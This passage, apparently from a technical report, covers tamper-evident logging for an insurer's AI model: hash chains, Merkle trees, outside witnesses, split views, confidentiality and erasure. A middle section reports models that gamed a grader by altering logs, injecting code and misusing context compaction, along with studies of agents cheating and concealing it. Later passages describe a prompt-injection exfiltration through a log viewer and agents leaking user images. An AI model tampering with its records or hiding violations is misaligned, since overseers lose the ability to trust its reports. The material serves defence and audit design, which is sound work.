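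Suppose Nitro saves a tag after every 100 records and an intruder changes record 250. The saved tags at 100 and 200 match the auditor's calculation, but those from 300 onwards do not. The auditor can then rely on records 1 to 200 and knows that the first change is in records 201 to 300. Zhao and colleagues concede that this has limited use if the intruder can wipe the whole disk, and suggest pairing Nitro with write-once storage.

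The other problem was speed, because a server's processor cores have to wait for each other to sign if they share one key. Nitro gives each core its own key, state and running tag. This weakens its guarantee a little, since an attacker has 36 tags to attack on the 36-core test machine instead of one. The keys and states took up about 1.2 kilobytes on that machine. KennyLoggings saves time by computing 200,000 keys in advance, which fill 3.2 megabytes. Those keys are for records not yet written, so an attacker who read them before acting could later forge the records of the attack.

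Zhao and colleagues compared the systems on seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and a compilation of the Linux kernel, and ran each test 30 times. The table gives the smallest and largest shares of records lost across the seven tests at the heaviest load.

| System | Seals its records | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's sealing added | Yes | 9.8% | 52.1% |
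| eAudit | No | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% | 2.2% |

Zhao and colleagues did not run KennyLoggings, so its losses at this load are unknown. QuickLog2 loses records because it builds on Auditd, the standard Linux logging program, which discards them when it falls behind. QuickLog2 also added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it was logging. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as a browser and a web server.

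eAudit is a fast logger with no protection against tampering. Adding Nitro's cryptography to it raised its losses to between a tenth and a half of all records, as the second row of the table shows. Further tests with the simulated mail server separated the effects of Nitro's two main design changes. At the heaviest load, per-core signing accounted for 80% of the variation in running time, and better-timed transfers between memory buffers accounted for 53% of the variation in lost records. Nitro also shrinks each record before signing it, to an average of 24 bytes in the mail-server test, compared with 850 for Auditd.

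When a sealed log loses a record, the evidence in that record is gone. If the system drops the record after adding its tag to the running tag, the check also fails, just as it would if someone had deleted the record. An operator therefore needs a separate count of dropped records to tell overload from tampering.

A variant called Nitro-R discards repeats before signing. If a process makes the same system call with the same arguments more than once within a second, Nitro-R keeps only the first record. This cut redundant records by 88% in the stress tests and 50% in the everyday ones. Nitro-R would be a poor choice for the insurer's AI log, where a record of five refused attempts to pay the same unknown account is much more useful to an investigator than a record of one.

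Zhao and colleagues also tested Nitro against two known attacks, running the experiments 20 times. In one attack, an exploit left 25 relevant records in the log, and the testers cut the log at a random point. The other used recorded events from a backdoor in the Firefox browser. Nitro detected the tampering every time and identified the untouched records. In these runs, it saved an encrypted tag after every record. It saves fewer tags in ordinary use, so it would locate a change less precisely.

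### The load from model calls

All these results concern operating-system logs, which grow far faster than a log of model calls. Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) measured a single hash chain shared by several writers in *CUSTOS*, a design for saving evidence before automated defences shut down a compromised program. The chain took about 600,000 records a second, some 260,000 times the insurer's average, though the test ran in memory, with no disk or network. They also added a chained record to each request on a working gateway that handled roughly 2,600 to 3,200 requests a second. Throughput fell by 1.9% to 3.0% when the access rules ran inside the gateway program. The insurer could use one chain with one key without a noticeable slowdown.

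Nitro's figures matter more for the server that holds the model weights, because that server's operating-system log may be the only record of which program opened the weights file. A thief could flood the server with activity before opening the file, and a logger that drops most of its records under load could then lose the evidence.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are inconvenient for an outsider who wants to check a single record. Suppose a regulator knows the last hash of a day's log and wants to confirm that the log contains a particular payment record. The regulator has to recompute the chain from that record to the end, which requires every later record, possibly 2 gigabytes of other customers' claims.

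A Merkle tree shortens the check. With eight records, the program hashes each one to get N₁ to N₈. It then hashes these values in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value is left. The digits in a hash's subscript show which records it covers. Crosby and Wallach proposed tree-based logs of this kind in 2009, and Certificate Transparency, the public system that logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity, relies on the same two proofs.

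| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H(N₁₂₃₄, N₅₆₇₈) |
| Fours | N₁₂₃₄ = H(N₁₂, N₃₄), N₅₆₇₈ = H(N₅₆, N₇₈) |
| Pairs | N₁₂ = H(N₁, N₂), N₃₄, N₅₆, N₇₈ |
| Single records | N₁, N₂, N₃, N₄, N₅, N₆, N₇, N₈ |

An inclusion proof shows that a given record is in the tree. For record 3, the proof consists of the hashes N₄, N₁₂ and N₅₆₇₈. The regulator hashes record 3 to get N₃, combines N₃ with N₄ to get N₃₄, combines N₁₂ with N₃₄ to get N₁₂₃₄, and combines N₁₂₃₄ with N₅₆₇₈ to get a root. If that root matches the one the regulator already holds, record 3 is in the log and unaltered. The regulator does not need to see any of the other seven records.

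Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Since 2¹⁸ is 262,144, a day's 200,000 records fit in 18 levels, and a proof needs at most 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes. A proof for a year's 73 million records needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to. Suppose the regulator kept the root of the log when it had six records, H(N₁₂₃₄, N₅₆), and now receives the root for eight. The insurer supplies N₁₂₃₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈. The regulator recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root, H(N₁₂₃₄, H(N₅₆, N₇₈)), from all three. If both match the roots the regulator already has, the first six records are unchanged.

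Trees have the same weakness as plain chains, because the insurer can alter a record and rebuild the tree. The regulator can detect the change only if it kept an old root to compare with the new one. An inclusion proof also cannot reveal a payment that was never logged.

Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, use inclusion proofs as receipts between smart devices. A trusted third party, called a notary, builds a tree every hour from the hashes that each device sends in. A device that took part in an exchange can request proof that the other device logged the exchange, and the proof stays valid even if the other device later destroys its log. The insurer's payment system could collect a receipt for every draft the assistant sends it. A record's position in the tree depends on its timestamp, and the notary keeps extra data for each short stretch of time. An investigator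 can use this data to place a change to within a second, whereas the root alone would narrow it only to the hour. The extra data takes up about 8 kilobytes an hour for each device.

### The CUSTOS tampering trials

Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested whether a chain with periodic signatures catches edits. They built a log of 10,000 entries, linked each to the one before with SHA-256, and signed the chain after every 1,000 entries. In each of 1,000 trials, they changed a stored field, deleted an entry or replaced the name of the user behind an action. The next signature exposed the change in every trial.

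That result is expected from the mathematics of hashing, so the trials mainly test the software. By the 3/*n* rule, they suggest with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than about 0.3% of edits of these kinds. Srinivasan and Paramadilok claim only that it detects changes made after a signature covers the entry, and only while the signing key and the evidence store are secure. They did not test an attack in which an intruder steals the key, and the software would not detect an entry that was already false when it was added to the chain.

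The insurer takes about seven minutes to log 1,000 entries at its average rate, and much longer at night. An intruder who acts within that time could rewrite the unsigned part of the chain. A signature took about 0.16 milliseconds on the test machine, so the insurer could sign each of its 200,000 daily records using about 32 seconds of processor time a day. It should sign them on a separate machine so that an intruder on the logging server doesn't also get the key.

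### Keys, formats and clocks

Operators' mistakes undermine these methods more often than intruders break the cryptography. The simplest mistake is to keep the key on the same machine as the log. A MAC key in a settings file on the logging server adds almost no protection to a plain chain, because whoever can rewrite the log can usually read the settings. Changing the key after every record does not help if the first key is still on the machine. The instructions for *waxseal*, an open-source logging library for AI agents released in 2026, are to leave the first key with the verifier instead. Backups can undo this precaution, because a nightly disk snapshot may preserve the key in use at midnight, from which an intruder can compute all later keys. Python, which the library uses, also cannot reliably wipe old keys from memory, according to the library's documentation.

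Changing the format of a log's records can cause false alarms. The developer of waxseal describes a production system whose owners added fields to the hash calculation without marking which records used the new rule, so every older record failed its check at once. In a second case, from August 2026, an agent-memory tool called beads released a database change by mistake. When its developers went back to the previous version, the program would not open the newer database unless the safety check was switched off. Both cases come from the developer's own account, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce. If the insurer adds a twelfth field to its records in June and the checker requires twelve fields in every record, all the records from May look altered. After 6 million false alarms in one night, staff may well ignore the next real one.

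The library avoids this by storing a fingerprint of the format with each record. A checker that doesn't recognise the fingerprint reports the record as unverifiable rather than tampered with. The insurer could do much the same by putting a version number inside each sealed record and keeping the old checking programs. It also has to keep the order and spelling of the fields constant, since reordering the same data changes the hash.

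Clocks matter when there is more than one log. A single chain fixes the order of its own records regardless of their timestamps, but investigators have to merge records from the gateway, the harness and the payment system. If the payment system's clock is three seconds behind, its record of a draft may carry an earlier time than the handler's request, making the payment look unrequested. Zhao and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem because Nitro keeps a separate log for each core. They merged the logs by timestamp and core number, and the order of related events matched that of a single central log in every stress test. The method assumes that the clocks agree or differ by a known amount, which is much easier to arrange between cores of one machine than between several servers. Koisser and Sadeghi assume only that clocks agree to within seconds, and warn that a resolution of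 one millisecond would be impractical.

Schneier and Kelsey's paper describes a remedy that does not depend on clocks, in which two machines can write each other's latest hash into their own logs. If the harness sends its latest hash with each payment request and the payment system records it, the payment system must have made that record after everything the hash covers. An intruder who rewrites the harness's log then also has to rewrite the payment system's log to avoid detection.

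## Placing the proof outside the operator's control

An insurer that holds its own log can delete an unapproved payment from March's records, rebuild and re-sign the chain in about a minute, and hand a regulator a file that passes every check. Changing the key after every record does not stop this if the insurer also runs the verifier and so still has the first key.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes the same weakness in an open-source Python package that writes an AI agent's actions to a hash chain, which anyone can check without a key or an account. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, compares this with SOC 2, a common security audit that requires an independent accredited auditor because customers shouldn't have to rely on what a vendor says about itself.

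### What a witness stores

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records in the log and the latest hash. Engineers call this anchoring the log. Suppose that at 10:43 on 12 March, just after the burst-pipe request, the witness stores a count of 48,210,500 and the hash of that record. In August an investigator starts from an earlier stored value, recomputes the chain up to record 48,210,500, and compares the result with the hash stored in March. If the insurer has altered or removed a record in that stretch, the hashes differ. If it has cut off the end of the log, the file has fewer records than the stored count.

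The witness needs only a count and a hash, not claim data. Together these take up about 40 bytes, so storing them every minute for a year takes 21 megabytes. The harder requirement is independence, because an insurer that runs its own witness can change both copies. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he plans to fund the package by selling a hosted witness service, but the insurer could use its external auditor instead.

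A witness stores the hash of whatever log it is given, so it cannot reveal a payment that the insurer never recorded. Finding a missing payment requires a second record that the audited party does not write. In one of Zhao's examples, an independent gateway log shows four emails where the agent's own log shows three. Approvals also need an outside record, because agents often record the approvals themselves.

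### The exposure window

Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite the records made since the witness last stored a hash. At the insurer's average rate of 200,000 records a day, anchoring every minute leaves up to about 139 records unprotected, and anchoring every hour leaves up to about 8,300. If all the calls fall within a ten-hour working day, these figures rise to about 333 and 20,000.

The window also limits what a witness can prove about the order of events. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring a human approval and the action that follows it separately, so that an auditor can check which came first. This works only if the approval is anchored before the action happens. If a clerk approves a payment at 10:43:10 and the system releases it at 10:43:40, an anchor at 10:44 covers both, and the auditor has to rely on the insurer's own log for their order. The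 payment system could hold the payment until the witness acknowledges the approval, which would delay each payment by a few seconds at most.

### Seven ways to anchor or attest a log

The witness can be an organisation, a technical service or a piece of hardware. The cost ratings below for signed digests, timestamps, transparency logs and blockchains come from *Agent Flight Recorder*, which based them on argument rather than side-by-side tests.

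| Option | Who or what must be trusted | Cost | Delay before protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage in a separate account | The account's owner and the storage provider | Ordinary storage fees | Seconds after upload |
| Cloud provider's signed digests | The provider and its signing key | Negligible | About an hour with Amazon's CloudTrail |
| Timestamp authority | The authority and its signing key | Low | Usually seconds |
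| Public transparency log | The log's operator, or its witnesses | Low | Seconds to hours, depending on the log |
| Blockchain | The network's continued operation and resistance to rewriting | Medium | Seconds to minutes |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and the approved program | Special servers and engineering work | None for signing; the log still needs an anchor |
| Receipts from the recipient | The party that received the action | Changes to the recipient's software | None: the receipt comes with the action |

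Write-once storage is the simplest defence against an intruder or a dishonest administrator. Some cloud services can lock a file so that even the account's owner cannot delete it before a set date. But if the insurer owns the account, it decides what to upload and what to show the regulator. The regulator therefore needs direct read access to see an original file as well as any later replacement.

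CloudTrail records calls to Amazon's cloud services and signs digests of its log files. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that these signatures cover the record of the calls but not a model's prompts and answers. The signatures could help show that a program fetched a claim file, but not what the handler asked the model. They are also weak evidence in a dispute with Amazon itself.

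A timestamp authority signs a statement that a particular hash existed at a particular time. This would expose a log that the insurer rewrote in August, because the new hash could not have a March timestamp. But an insurer that plans ahead could still get two versions stamped in March, one with the unapproved payment and one without, and decide later which to present. A public log would let others find both hashes.

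Trusted hardware can help with omissions as well as edits. An enclave is a protected area of a processor in which a program can run without interference from the server's owner. The hardware signs a statement of which program is running there, a process called attestation. If the gateway for all the assistant's tool calls ran in an enclave, a regulator could check that it was the published version, with its logging intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this to future work and warns that a stolen attestation key or a leak from the enclave would still be a risk.

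*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives its highest evidence grade to a similar arrangement, in which an enclave signs an agent's tool calls and commits them to a witnessed log. In its contrasting example, a company's internal auditors use a second agent to recheck purchase orders and invoices. The second agent shares the first one's model family and connections, and works from logs that an operator with access to the server can rewrite. The paper's protocol rates that audit no higher than the first agent's report on itself.

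With receipts, the service that an agent calls records the call, rather than the agent's operator. Seyedkazemi Ardebili summarises a 2026 design called Notarized Agents, in which services sign receipts for the calls they receive, encrypt them for the agent's owner and publish them in a witnessed log. The insurer owns its payment system, so the useful receipt would come from the bank that pays the money out. A regulator who gets the bank's full list of receipts can find a payment that the insurer never logged. However, no outside party would issue a receipt when the assistant only shows a handler somebody else's injury claim.

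### Split views

An operator can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Suppose the insurer's log splits after record 500. The regulator receives a version without the unapproved payment, and the external auditor receives one with it. Both versions have valid hashes and signatures, and the operator can prove to each checker that their version has only grown since they last looked. Neither checker can detect the split without comparing hashes with the other.

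The designers of Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, recognised this problem. Seyedkazemi Ardebili recounts that they called for checkers to exchange the signed roots they had seen, but left the method to later work. Syta and colleagues supplied a method in which several independent witnesses sign each new root before anyone accepts it. A witness that requires a consistency proof from the last root it signed will refuse to sign a conflicting branch.

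The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for two conflicting versions of the log to be approved. If three of five witnesses must sign, the first three could approve one version and the last three the other, so only the third would have to cheat by signing both. If four must sign, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so at least three would have to cheat.

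A blockchain makes the comparison easier because everyone can read the same list of roots. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested this by creating forks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Its hash chain and Merkle trees detected none of them because both branches were valid. Comparing the branches with the published roots exposed all ten. The checker still has to know which blockchain identity belongs to the operator, so the insurer should publish that identity in a signed document that everyone can read. Otherwise it could use a separate identity for each version of the log.

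### Two designs and their measured costs

The *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype covers every step from a tool call to a public anchor. For each call, it records what the model proposed, which rules and human approvals allowed it, what actually ran, and what changed. It also records the documents and code involved and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the format varies between models and some providers forbid logging it.

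The program groups events into batches and computes a Merkle root Mₜ for each. It then links each batch to the previous one by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where ‖ joins the two values, and publishes Rₜ on a blockchain. Deleting a whole batch breaks the link to the next one.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, or about ten seconds a day for the insurer's 200,000 calls. Each event used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. With batches of 100, roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because it triggered the signing of a blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background. The speed tests used mostly artificial workloads, although a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed broadly the same pattern.

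The designers found that each anchor used 91,800 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work, on a test network. They converted this to dollars using assumed fees and an ether price of $2,500. An anchor would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum's main network and $0.0023 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches. The insurer would pay the following:

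| Anchoring interval | Records exposed at the average rate | Layer-2 cost per year | Main-network cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | Up to 139 | $1,200 | $3.6 million |
| Every hour | Up to 8,300 | $20 | $60,000 |

The insurer probably doesn't need even the cheaper network. The designers recommend a blockchain mainly for parties that haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance, and an insurer and its regulator can choose a witness before any dispute arises. Whichever anchor they choose, the insurer still has to store the records, and someone has to check that the anchors keep arriving, since an operator could delay them to gain time to edit the records.

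NovaFabric relies on several outside parties instead of a blockchain. It packages the record of an agent's run, signs the package, gets a timestamp from an authority and enters the signature in a Merkle log. Witnesses also sign the log's roots. NovaFabric signs the package away from the machine that runs the agent, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the key can still sign a false record.

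In tests, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering tried and recorded every expected model call and every call made through a common tool protocol. Its average completeness score was only 0.652 because it does not yet capture some kinds of event. The score was measured against the evidence streams that each of ten test scenarios should have produced. During testing, Seyedkazemi Ardebili also compared the record with a list of what it should have contained and found an earlier fault that had silently left three of those streams unrecorded.

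In a larger test on 314 machines in ten regions, NovaFabric's intake lost nothing but handled at most 61.6 requests a second. One request in a hundred took 26.8 seconds or longer. The insurer's average load is far below that limit. A system near the limit would have a longer exposure window than its anchoring schedule suggests, because records waiting to enter the log are not yet protected.

### Agents that edit their own records

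In these designs the likely forger is an intruder or the operator, but an agent can also have a reason to edit the log if an accurate record would make it lose a reward. OpenAI described such attempts in its August 2026 technical report on the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The models were taking a test in which they had to find and exploit software flaws. Some looked for the answers elsewhere, then sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to keep the automated grader from detecting it.

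Their methods included putting malicious code into the grader's container, printing misleading output, and abusing context compaction, in which a harness shortens an agent's history to save space. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders or monitors. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. These findings cover only the attempts OpenAI noticed, although the models discussed their deception openly in their written reasoning, which made it easier to find.

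*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) explains that editing the local logs achieved little because they were not the authoritative record. In their own experiment on cheating in 20 small coding tasks, the researchers also used a log outside the agent's container to record every action, and compared what the models did with what they reported. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict between its code and the instructions in 84% of the cases where it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. An agent's own account is therefore a poor substitute for an outside log.

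Qin, Schmotz and colleagues also published a study of trace tampering in 2026. Automated monitoring depends on preventing such tampering. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system in which a language model inspects selected actions before they run and can have the agent stopped. Its designers assume that attackers cannot delete, change or misattribute recorded events. A second logging machine would bring the insurer closer to meeting that assumption, provided that neither the assistant nor its tools can write to it.

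### When more audits lead to more concealment

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show how auditing agents more often can partly backfire. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and if it violates, it also decides how much effort to spend on hiding the evidence. More audits deter some agents, but those that still violate conceal more, so the chance of catching them can fall.

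For example, using invented numbers, suppose a violation gains an agent *g*, the operator audits a share *a* of actions, and the penalty for a detected violation is 100. An audit always detects an open violation. Concealing the violation lowers the agent's payoff by 4 and reduces the chance that an audit detects it to 20%. An open violation then has an expected value of *g* − 100*a*, and a concealed one *g* − 4 − 20*a*. The agent picks the option with the higher value, or complies if neither is positive.

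| Share audited | Agent with a gain of 5 | Agent with a gain of 10 | Chance of catching the second agent's violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4% |
| 10% | Complies | Violates and conceals | 2% |
| More than 30% | Complies | Complies | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 10% stops the first agent but halves the chance of catching the second. A tenfold penalty would lower the 30% threshold to 3%. But if the agent could erase all the evidence, still giving up 4 to do so, it would gain 6 from a violation whatever the audit rate or penalty. If outside records made concealment useless, auditing just over 10% of actions would stop both agents at the original penalty.

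Gans and Holden prove that rare, random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to learn beforehand which actions the operator will audit, and the operator must be able to impose a penalty greater than the loss of the task's reward. They argue that in OpenAI's case the evidence of the main violation survived, but the other two conditions failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so they had nothing to lose by cheating on a task they could not otherwise solve. The grader was also fixed in advance, so it was worth the agents' effort to study it. Giving agents some credit for stopping would reduce the gain from cheating.

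The model assumes that agents understand the audit odds and weigh them against the reward, that the operator keeps to its announced audit policy, and that an agent loses something by concealment. Gans and Holden acknowledge that an AI agent may lose nothing by concealment if it uses the operator's computers, and that a penalty on paper may not change what the agent prefers. The coding experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gives reason to doubt the first assumption. A threat of review deterred only one of the main models, whereas one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. The tasks were small, so the result may not hold for an agent with more to gain.

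The insurer can meet the timing condition with almost no extra work by drawing each day's audit sample at random after the witness has stored that day's last hash. The assistant then cannot know in advance which payments a person will check, and once the sample is drawn, nobody can alter the sampled records without causing a mismatch.

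## Keeping prompts and outputs confidential

An outside witness needs only a count and a hash to vouch for the insurer's log, but anyone investigating why the assistant drafted a payment has to read the prompt. The insurer therefore has to store text about customers' injuries, debts and family disputes, and that text also ends up in places other than the audit log.

### Copies of a prompt

The burst-pipe request can leave at least seven copies between the handler's keyboard and the archive.

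| Copy | How it can leak | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | An intruder reads requests after the gateway decrypts them | Encrypt the connections behind the gateway too; keep request text out of debugging files |
| Cache | A fast reply reveals that somebody sent a similar prompt earlier | Keep a separate cache for each team, with a short expiry |
| Model server memory | Another program on the same chip reads leftover data | Clear memory between users; use confidential computing |
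| Monitoring tool | A break-in at an outside supplier exposes its copy | Send counts and timings instead of text |
| Audit log | Someone finds an open database or steals an administrator's credential | Encrypt each record and keep the keys elsewhere |
| Backup | Old copies survive a deletion | Encrypt backups, give them a fixed expiry, and back up keys separately |
| Reviewer's screen | The reviewer copies the text, or hidden content in an answer runs in the browser | Display plain text only; log every view with a reason |

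Caches are an easily overlooked way for prompts to leak. A model server keeps the calculations it has done for the start of a prompt, so it replies sooner when another prompt begins with the same words. In 2025 Gu and colleagues at Stanford University timed the replies of commercial model services and found seven companies, including OpenAI, that shared this cache among all their customers. Someone who guessed how another customer's prompt began could test the guess by measuring the delay. The insurer can safely share the cached system prompt among its handlers, but it should keep cached claim text separate.

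Memory on the model server can leak in a similar way. The security company Trail of Bits showed in 2024 that one program could read data another had left in the fast memory of some graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. That data was enough to reconstruct a language model's answers.

When an operator uses outside monitoring tools, more companies hold its data. In November 2025 OpenAI warned its developer customers that data exported in a break-in at Mixpanel, a web analytics company, might include their names, email addresses and approximate locations. The export did not include prompts or answers, so the main danger was more convincing phishing emails. If an operator sent full requests to such a tool, a similar break-in would expose the prompts too.

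Even opening a log can leak its contents. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes an attack on the page where developers read their apps' past conversations. A prompt injection made the model respond with an image link that had the user's data in its address. Even if the app refused to display that response, the log page loaded the image when a developer later opened the conversation, which sent the data to the attacker. After PromptArmor published the flaw, OpenAI confirmed it and began work on a fix.

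### Exposures in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found a log database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that required no password. Its researchers reached it within minutes by checking about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses for services on unusual network ports. One table had more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with users' chats and secret API keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

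If DeepSeek had encrypted each record and stored the keys on another system, visitors to its open database would have found only ciphertext. Disk encryption would not have helped, because a database decrypts its files for anyone who can run a query. Visitors also had full control over the database's contents, so they could have edited the log as well as read it.

A much larger exposure followed in early 2026. The news site 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes questions to other companies' models, had misconfigured its Google Firebase storage. The error let a researcher access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Even if the companies running the models had deleted every prompt immediately, the app's own copies would still have been exposed.

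In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a leak that involved no intruder. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing systems sent data to outside websites. In 53 instances, they posted images that users had put into ChatGPT to image-hosting sites, under links that the sites did not list publicly. The images came from people who had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI got most of the images taken down and was still working on the rest. The number is small, but the case adds an eighth copy to the list, the one in a training set. Any agent that works with the set can access the prompts in it, and an agent with internet access can send them anywhere.

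An eavesdropper can also learn about a conversation without decrypting it. Most assistants send an answer a few words at a time, and the size and timing of each encrypted packet depend partly on those words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft recorded the encrypted replies of 28 models and trained classifiers to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. Many of the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged).

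Such scores can mislead when the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate flags about 100 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated performance at that ratio. For many of the models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without flagging any others. An internet provider or a government could miss most of the people who ask about a topic and still be nearly certain about the ones it identifies.

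McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending words in larger groups, and inserting dummy packets. All three weakened the attack without stopping it. OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers added padding after the researchers contacted them. The insurer could more simply send each answer in one piece. An eavesdropper would then see only the answer's total length and the delay, but the handler would wait a few seconds longer for the first word.

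### Redaction and hashing

Redaction removes identifying details before a program stores the text. Fixed patterns work well for card numbers and API keys, which have a regular format. Names, addresses and descriptions of people require a language model or a similar classifier, which sometimes misses identifying details or removes harmless text.

*De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dernoncourt et al., 2017) reports a system that found 97.38% of the identifying words in one standard set of hospital notes. Of the words it flagged, 98.32% were identifying. Suppose the insurer's redactor performs equally well and each record has five identifying words. It would miss about 26,000 of the million identifying words it processes each day. If the errors were independent, about 12% of records, or 25,000 a day, would still contain at least one identifying word. Newer models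 may do better, but claims handlers write less carefully than doctors.

Text can identify someone even after every name is removed, because the remaining details may fit only one person, such as a town's mayor whose kitchen flooded on 3 March. OpenAI anonymises consumer data before training, but people familiar with its practices told Reuters that this does not always remove every personal detail, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem*. Redaction is therefore better suited to copies that many people use, such as those for testing and statistics. It also destroys evidence, so the audit log needs the full text in encrypted form.

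An attacker can recover a sensitive value from its hash by hashing every possible value and looking for the match. Some developers still rely on hashing because SHA-256 is considered irreversible, but this attack doesn't require reversing it. The insurer's claim numbers, such as C-58113, have five digits, so an attacker can hash all 100,000 in well under a second. UK mobile numbers have nine digits after the initial 07, which gives a billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can compute several billion hashes a second.

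Whole prompts can be guessed too. Anyone who knows how handlers phrase their questions could hash "Is claim C-58113 payable? If so, draft the payment." with every possible claim number and look for a match in the log. Ojewale and colleagues chose request hashes for their logging library to protect privacy, but the hashes would do little to protect a prompt like this one.

A MAC solves most of the problem. If the program stores MAC(*k*, claim number) instead of a plain hash, an analyst can still see that two records concern the same claim, but only someone with the key *k* can test guesses. The insurer therefore has to keep *k* away from the people who use the hashed data.

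### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

Suppose the policyholder in the burst-pipe case closes their account and asks the insurer to delete their data. If the insurer complies by deleting the records from an ordinary hash chain, the chain will fail its check, just as it would after tampering.

The usual solution is to encrypt every record under its own random key. For record *i*, the logging program draws a key kᵢ and computes three values:

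- the ciphertext, cᵢ = Enc(kᵢ, recordᵢ)
- its hash, dᵢ = H(cᵢ)
- the next link in the chain, hᵢ = H(dᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The program writes cᵢ, dᵢ and hᵢ to the log and puts kᵢ in a separate key store. To erase record 2, the insurer destroys k₂. A checker can still compute d₂ from c₂ and then h₂ from d₂ and h₁, so it can verify every link. Only someone who already has a copy of the text or the key can still read the record.

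The insurer can then delete c₂ as well, because the chain depends only on its hash, d₂. Destroying the key is still necessary, since copies of c₂ may survive in backups or in write-once storage that the insurer cannot change before a set date. d₂ is a hash of the ciphertext because a hash of the original text would let anyone test guesses against it after the deletion.

A year's 73 million keys, at 32 bytes each, take up only about 2.3 gigabytes. The insurer also needs an index from each customer to their records, and it has to delete the customer's entry from it at the end. Names of handlers and approvers should have separate keys, so that the insurer can erase a prompt's contents and keep the evidence of who approved the payment.

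The keys must not be derived from a master secret, as they are in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, because the verifier could use that secret to recreate a record's key after it was destroyed. If the insurer keeps backups of the key store for 30 days, a deletion takes 30 days to become final.

A dishonest operator could destroy the key to an unapproved payment's record and claim that a customer had requested it. Each deletion therefore needs its own log entry with the date, the reason and the person who approved it, and an auditor should be able to compare these entries with customers' requests. With AES-GCM, a very common encryption method, the operator could also choose two keys in advance and build one ciphertext that decrypts to a different message under each, then show one message to a regulator and the other to an auditor. Including a hash of kᵢ in the chained data prevents this, because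 only one key will match it. The hash reveals nothing useful, since nobody can guess a random 256-bit key.

### Destroyed keys and data-protection law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased but does not define erasure. Regulators have come close to accepting the destruction of an encryption key as erasure of the data it protects.

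In 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, wrote that destroying the secret behind an encrypted or keyed value comes close to the effect of erasure, but it left open whether the two are legally equivalent. Austria's authority went further the same year, in a case about an insurance company that had anonymised a person's records instead of deleting them. It accepted this as erasure, even if some future technique might allow the records to be reconstructed.

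The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, was more cautious in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. It considers personal data to be personal even when encrypted, and advises against putting it on a blockchain where that conflicts with data-protection principles. The Board is concerned that a public chain keeps ciphertext forever, while today's encryption may not stay secure that long. An ordinary audit log carries less of this risk because the insurer can delete the ciphertext too and keep only its hash.

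An insurer that destroys the key, deletes the ciphertext wherever it can and lets its backups expire therefore has a strong argument that it has complied, though the EU's highest court has not settled the point. It may also have grounds to refuse an erasure request, because Article 17 does not apply where another law requires the insurer to keep the data or where it needs the data for a legal claim, such as a dispute over a payment.

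### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can suspend a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output data it would otherwise have deleted, so that the plaintiffs could search it for evidence.

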